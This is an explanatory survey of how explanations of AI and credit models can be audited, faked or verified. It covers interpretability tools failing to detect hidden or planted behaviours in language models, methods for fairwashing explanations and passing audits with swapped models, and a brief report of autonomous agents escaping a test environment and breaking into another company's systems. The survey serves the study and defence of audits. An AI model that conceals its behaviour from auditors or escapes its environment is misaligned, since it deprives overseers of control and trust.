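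Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Even so, interpretability tools detected the quirks much more easily after some training methods than after others. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into a model's normal training data, and much harder when a model had learned them by imitating another model. A harmful aim that arises during ordinary training could therefore be harder to find than most planted ones.

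### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that had arisen naturally. An automated system searched for odd responses, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "min" and "max", although "max" did not set the highest value. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

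The researchers then asked a second language model to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. For Gemma, the score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

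The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour. The predicting model used the tools, but they misled it about as often as they helped.

This evidence has limits too. The researchers did not let the tools alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. They also chose behaviours whose causes they could demonstrate by editing a prompt. The tools might do better on questions that such edits cannot settle, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, but their answers would be hard to check.

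### Suggesting, supporting and clearing

Explanations can be useful for suggesting hypotheses even if they are often wrong, because a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. Researchers disagree about how much help auditors need with finding hypotheses. Sheshadri and colleagues consider finding the right hypothesis the hard part and checking it easy, while Karvonen and colleagues think choosing between hypotheses matters more. Karvonen and colleagues gave two Claude models descriptions of four odd behaviours, including the replies in Russian that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had traced to faulty training data. For each behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts.

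Both views are reasonable because the auditors had different tasks. In AuditBench, the auditor had to find the odd behaviour among everything the model could do. The Claude models started with a description of the odd behaviour, written by researchers who knew its cause. Explanations are probably more useful for finding a problem than for guessing the cause of a known one.

An explanation supports a claim that a model is faulty only if the explanation is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In Liu and Yang's stroke-model audits, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. If the prior chance of a flaw were 30%, such a report would raise it to at most 33%.

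Checking the first problem on the list makes the report much more informative. In 68 of 72 runs on models with a planted flaw, the first problem was that flaw. The first problem passed the researchers' check in only 6 of 24 runs on models without one. With the same prior, a first problem that passes the check raises the chance of a planted flaw to about 62%. Doubt remains partly because ordinary models also have real irregularities.

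Evidence about how a model behaves is also not evidence about the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected medical relationships in the models without planted flaws. Only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors.

Clearing a model of suspicion is the most demanding use of an explanation, because the auditor must rule out that a faulty model would also have looked clean. If an auditor starts with a 30% chance of a hidden behaviour, uses the best AuditBench tool, recognises every correct guess and never accuses a sound model, finding nothing would lower that chance to 15%. With the average success rate for the hardest group of models, the chance would fall only to 25%.

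Checking whether a loan model uses gender is easier, because the regulator knows exactly what to test. They can change only the gender in thousands of applications and see whether any decisions change. Any change shows that the model uses gender. If there are no changes, that is strong evidence that the model does not use the recorded gender directly, provided it treats the altered applications like real ones, but it could still rely on other features that correlate with gender.

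## Checking explanations from outside

How much an outsider can find out about an explanation depends mostly on which parts of the system they can access. An applicant refused by a bank usually has only a letter. A regulator who wants to test the bank's model by changing the gender in thousands of applications needs the bank's permission to run it.

| What the checker can reach | What they can establish | What stays open |
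|---|---|---|
| One explanation | It fits the applicant's record and the decision | Whether the model decided for that reason |
| The model's decisions | Whether changing a feature changes decisions, and whether decisions contradict the explanations | Whether the same model decides about real applicants |
| The weights | How that model treats any record, and whether rerunning the explanation method gives the same result | Whether the bank uses those weights |
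| The whole system, including code, training data and logs | Which model decided, and how the bank produced the explanation | Which of several reasonable explanations is the right one |

### One explanation

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider of a remote model to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. This is illegal, so he may blame their white shoes instead. The people he refuses can check that they are wearing white shoes, but not that he refuses everyone who wears them.

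A bank can do the same. It first decides with a biased model $C$. It then finds a second model $C'$ that uses only acceptable features and gives this applicant the same decision, and it explains $C'$. Such a model always exists, because if a classifier that uses only acceptable features gives the opposite decision, reversing all its outputs produces one that matches. Half of all possible classifiers on those features therefore match the bank's decision. The explanation can be perfectly faithful to $C'$ and reveal nothing about $C$.

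Le Merrer and Trédan wrote an algorithm that does this with decision trees. Suppose the bank's tree first checks gender, then refuses women who want a loan of more than 24 months and men who want one of more than 60. The algorithm removes the question about gender and keeps only the branch that applies to the applicant. If a woman and a man both ask for 48 months, she sees a tree that refuses loans over 24 months, and he sees one that refuses loans over 60. Each tree gives the same decision as the bank's tree for the person who sees it, but neither mentions gender.

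If these two applicants compare their trees, they will notice the contradiction. Le Merrer and Trédan call two records an incoherent pair if the records match on every acceptable feature but receive different decisions. They proved that a model has such a pair if and only if its decisions depend on an unacceptable feature. Finding one pair therefore proves this dependence, but ruling it out requires checking every possible record.

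To see how hard the search is, researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four features as unacceptable. They replaced people's values for these features with other people's values from the data and counted how often the decision changed. The last column of the table is calculated from the average rates in the second column.

| Features replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one |
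|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreign worker status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The paper gives higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but these correspond to a 99.9% chance, not the 99% it states. These networks are a hard case because nobody built them to discriminate. If a bank refused every woman and approved every man, the first pair that differed in gender would reveal the discrimination. But somebody has to submit the pairs, and the bank can limit how many queries it answers.

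### Pooled letters

Applicants who can't query the model can still pool their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied how many they would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule $g_x$ together with a region $R_x$ around the applicant $x$ in which the rule should match the model $f$. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom it doesn't:

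$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

If the bank has made up the rule, other people in the region will receive decisions that contradict it, but the contradiction can be found only if the pool contains their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, in the worst case, the number of letters needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of all applicants who fall into the smallest region. If a region covers one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 10,000 letters will contain about ten from that region. If it covers one in a million, the pool will probably contain no other letters from it.

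The region an explanation covers can become tiny when the data have many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, that limit is less than a billionth of the data. The researchers constructed this example to show the problem, and loan data may be easier to check. When the data have few features, they think people can check explanations from Anchors, a method that returns ranges of feature values within which the decision mostly stays the same.

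Their analysis doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation doesn't specify which other people it applies to. Most refusal letters have the same gap. A letter that only lists the length of the loan as the main reason contains no claim about other applicants, so the lender's decisions about them can't contradict it.

### Testing the decisions instead

An examiner who can run the model on records they choose, rather than records the bank chooses, can do much more. Bordt and colleagues consider explanations redundant once an examiner has this access, because even checking whether an explanation is related to the model requires querying the model's decisions. With the same access, the examiner can compare approval rates between groups or change one feature at a time.

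A truthful explanation can save an auditor many queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies audits that test whether a model uses a particular feature. Without explanations, the auditor submits random pairs of records that differ only in that feature until one pair gets two different decisions. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

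For a linear model, one counterfactual can be enough to reveal the relative weights of the features, because the shortest way to reverse the model's decision is to change every feature in proportion to its weight. If the weights for income, loan length and age are 3, 4 and 0, the closest counterfactual changes income and loan length in the ratio 3 to 4 and leaves age unchanged. Any feature that the closest counterfactual leaves unchanged therefore has a weight of zero.

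The proof assumes that every feature can take any value. If the bank records gender only as 0 or 1, the closest valid counterfactual may leave gender unchanged even though the model uses it.

For decision trees, the researchers used the path a record takes through the tree as its explanation. The auditor checks whether the feature appears on the path and, if it doesn't, changes a value to reach another branch. On average, the auditor needed 11 queries to discover that a 188-node tree used gender to predict income, compared with 248 for random testing. On credit data, the largest tree took 54 queries instead of 905.

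These savings depend on the bank telling the truth, as Yadav and her co-authors acknowledge. If the bank answers every query with a model other than the one it really uses, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. If only the explanations may be false, the auditor has to check them, which can take longer than doing without them. Checking how often an Anchors explanation holds, to within an error of $\Delta$, takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples, while finding a feature that matters in a share $\Delta$ of pairs without using explanations takes on the order of $1/\Delta$. With $\Delta=0.01$, that is roughly 10,000 samples against 100. Yadav and her co-authors conclude that when the bank is likely to lie, it is better to test the decisions alone.

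The reply therefore holds when providers are honest, but not in the disputes that Bordt and colleagues discuss, unless something else guarantees that the explanations are true. Query access also allows the tests for fairwashed surrogates and some of the tests for cherry-picked counterfactuals, with the limits already described.

### Scoring explanations without a right answer

An examiner with several explanations of the same decisions may want to know which is best. Nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with, so researchers have developed scores that don't need one. Two common scores measure how much the model's output changes when the examiner alters the features that an explanation ranks as important, or those it ranks as unimportant. Both require running the model on altered records, so a model with a separate rule for artificial records can distort these scores just as it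 distorts LIME's explanations.

AXE, the test in which Rawal and colleagues check how well an explanation's top features predict the model's decisions, avoids this by using only real records. For each person $i$, it predicts the decision $\hat y_i$ from those of the people most similar on these features. The score is the share of people for whom the prediction matches the model's actual decision, $f(x_i)$:

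$$\mathrm{AXE}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat y_i=f(x_i)\bigr]$$

where $m$ is the number of people.

Suppose the bank refuses all women and approves all men. If an explanation ranks gender first, AXE compares each woman with other women and correctly predicts a refusal every time. If an explanation ranks the instalments first, AXE compares each woman with women and men who pay similar instalments, and its prediction is often wrong.

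Rawal and colleagues tested the scores on ten models that use race or gender but mislead LIME or SHAP. For each model, they wrote explanations that named a single feature as important, either the one the model used or a decoy. A score passed if it rated the correct explanations higher. The score based on altering important features failed 3 of the 10 tests, the one based on altering unimportant features failed 7, and AXE failed none.

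On a German Credit model built to make LIME's explanations misleading, AXE scored the true explanations 1.00 and the decoy 0.68. The score that is calculated by altering important features was higher for the decoy, at 0.148 compared with 0.032 for the true explanations.

The test was easy in one respect, because each model used only one feature on real records and that feature almost perfectly predicted the decision. A model that combines 17 features may have no small set of features that predicts its decisions as well. AXE can still compare explanations of such a model, but the researchers give no cutoff below which a score would indicate manipulation.

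### Passing an audit and changing the model

A test of decisions covers only the decisions the auditor sees. A company can submit one model, then deploy another that makes the same decisions on every audited record but different ones elsewhere. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company can always add this way.

They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' approval rates. To widen the gap, the company can approve refused members of the favoured group and refuse approved members of the other. Let $N$ be the number of such people, $B$ the number of decisions the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Whichever decisions the auditor checks, the company can increase the gap by at least

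$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right\}$$

Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The bank could widen the gap by approving the 40 refused men and refusing the 40 approved women, so $N=80$. Even if an auditor checks 50 decisions and all of them are among these 80, the bank can still change the other 30 and raise the gap from 20 points to 50. A random sample of 50 would include only about 20 of the 80, so the bank could change about 60 and raise the gap to about 80 points.

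An audit sample should also reflect how fair the model is overall, which leaves the auditor less freedom to choose. Verma and colleagues derived a second bound for samples with equal numbers from each group whose measured gap is within $\alpha$ of the true gap $\Delta$. For two groups of equal size $s$, the company can add at least

$$\frac{N-\tfrac{B}{2}(1+\Delta+\alpha)}{s}$$

With the same bank, 50 checked decisions and a tolerance of 10 points, this is 47.5 points instead of 30.

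The bounds assume that the company can deploy any model. When the researchers limited the company to logistic regression or a neural network, it could add less unfairness than the formulas allow. Checking more decisions reduced the manipulation further but did not eliminate it. An auditor can make switching models harder by continuing to test the model after deployment, as long as the company can't distinguish the test applications from real ones.

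Auditors could combine their data to check more decisions, but some may secretly work for the company. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated auditors who test a language model on their private records and share only the totals. Two dishonest auditors out of 22 were enough to make an unfair model look fair.

The defence gives less weight to auditors whose totals are inconsistent between rounds, because dishonest auditors have to keep adjusting their invented numbers to cancel out the honest ones. With this defence, clearly unfair models never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit remained harder to judge.

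### Access to the weights

An auditor with the model's weights can run the model without the provider seeing the queries and can follow each record through the network. Goyal and colleagues measured how much this access helps with different tasks. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of a model they could inspect, and how many queries they could make.

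Access to the model's internals helped less than more queries and a larger auditing network when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average outputs. Access was decisive for detecting manipulation, where the auditor had to determine whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The hidden layers closest to the input helped most in that task. Access to one hidden layer provided most of the benefit in detecting lies by language models.

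The first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not hold for large commercial models. A developer who swaps responses could also hand over false internal values, unless the auditor runs the model independently. Even an auditor who has the weights can't tell from them whether the bank uses those weights to make its decisions.

### Proofs that a fixed model produced the explanation

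Cryptography can close this gap without revealing the weights. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a short string calculated from the weights that doesn't reveal them. The bank can't later produce different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation on secret data is correct without seeing the data.

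The procedure, which uses LIME, has five steps:

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes commitments to its weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and the bank either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them too.
2. The applicant submits their record and a random number of their own.
3. The bank combines the two numbers to generate LIME's altered records, so neither side can choose the random seed.
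4. The bank runs the model and LIME, then sends the applicant the decision, the explanation and a proof.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitments.

Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, so the researchers avoid repeating LIME's calculation inside the proof where they can. LIME searches for the linear model $w$ with the smallest loss $\ell(w)$. To avoid repeating this search, the bank supplies a number $b$ that is provably no larger than the smallest possible loss. If $\ell(w)-b$ is tiny, $w$ must be close to the best solution.

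The table shows how much computation one explanation takes on average on a server with 64 processors. BorderLIME is a variant of LIME that first looks for a nearby record with the opposite decision, then explains the model around that record. This helps when an applicant is so far from the cutoff that all of LIME's altered records get the same decision.

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
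| Checking the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

At this rate, 1,000 letters based on ordinary LIME would take the server about 20 hours, which would be feasible for a bank. But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, whereas those used in practice often have hundreds. LIME used only 300 altered records per explanation. Converting the networks to a number format that the proof software can handle also lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

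The proof rules out several of the manipulations described earlier. The bank can't explain a different model from the one that made the decision, invent an explanation or pick a convenient seed. The proof also partly supports the idea that explanations can speed up audits, because an auditor no longer has to trust the bank to calculate them correctly.

But a correct calculation can still mislead. If the bank commits to a model that applies a separate, harmless rule to artificial records, LIME correctly reports that rule and the proof is valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this, and suggest that cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained might help. Such a proof would help only if somebody also checked that the training procedure was acceptable.

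The proof also covers LIME's numbers but not the letter based on them, so a language model could still reverse the sign of a reason, or the bank could group the features misleadingly.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

A bank can give up much of its freedom to choose how it produces explanations without using a cryptographic proof. Before it receives the first application, it could file its explanation method, settings, reference records, rule for choosing seeds and letter template with a regulator. If it also files a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, the regulator can later check whether the bank has replaced the model. Someone at the regulator would have to see the model to rerun the explanation, which isn't necessary with a zero-knowledge proof.

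Advance commitment prevents the bank from choosing an explanation after seeing what each option would reveal about an applicant, but the bank can still test many procedures on last year's applicants and commit to the one that best hides gender's influence. For example, it could commit to comparing women only with other women, which always gives gender zero credit in SHAP. The regulator should therefore choose the procedure, or at least the question it has to answer. The bank also has to file a new commitment whenever it updates the model, and applicants need to know which version the bank used in their case.

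### Access to the whole system

An examiner who has the source code, training data and records of past decisions can determine which model made each decision and whether the bank ran the explanation method correctly. The examiner can also retrain the model with other settings. Bordt and colleagues note that these checks still don't identify one correct explanation, and that it is hard to argue that a bank should have chosen a different type of model if the one it chose predicts well.

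Outside investigators can be allowed inside a company and still have limited access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

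### Models that people can read

A bank could avoid a separate explanation by using a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. An applicant could then work out their own score, and a regulator could see whether the model uses gender. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

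A readable model protects applicants only if they know it is the one the bank uses. In the example with the two trees, each applicant received a readable model that was not the bank's. If the bank has to publish a single tree before anyone applies, it can't tailor the tree to each person, and anyone whose decision doesn't match the tree can prove the mismatch.

A readable rule can also disadvantage a group without naming it, for instance by deducting points for certain postcodes.

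Whether readability costs accuracy depends on the task. The trees in *XAudit* provide some evidence:

| Task | Smallest tree | Accuracy | Largest tree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 188 nodes | 85.1% | 1,158 nodes | 84.6% |
| Predicting credit default | 234 nodes | 81.1% | 1,030 nodes | 81.7% |
| Classifying forest cover | 119 nodes | 77.9% | 4,196 nodes | 87.4% |

A much larger tree was hardly better or even slightly worse for income and credit default, but almost 10 percentage points more accurate for forest cover. Most people couldn't take in even the small trees at a glance, although an applicant would need to follow only one path.

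### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Where it allows such decisions, Article 22 generally gives people the right to have a human step in, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which is not binding in the same way as the articles. Article 15 gives people the right to access "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers long disagreed about what this includes.

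The EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the person may see.

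The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the court didn't specify which of the many possible counterfactuals a company should give, so a bank could choose one that hides discrimination.

Legal experts have also found it hard to say which explanations comply with the GDPR. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed experts in AI and law several types of explanation of a credit decision, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied. They designed the study before the EU's AI Act was final, so it covers only the GDPR.

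Article 86 of the AI Act requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" and to cover the high-risk system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, even if another company built the system. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date appears unchanged. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties.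 A bank might therefore argue that applicants can't use the right until December 2027.

Neither law requires anyone to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model before a person receives it. The words "actually applied" imply that a false explanation breaches the GDPR, and data protection authorities can investigate. An authority or court that examines a trade secret claim may also see enough to compare the explanation with the model, although its task at that point is to decide what to disclose. Official guidance on the GDPR suggests that lenders tell applicants they regularly test their credit scoring for fairness, but those tests cover the scores, not the explanations. If a bank sends a false but plausible letter, the breach will probably come to light only if someone complains and an authority or court then examines the model.
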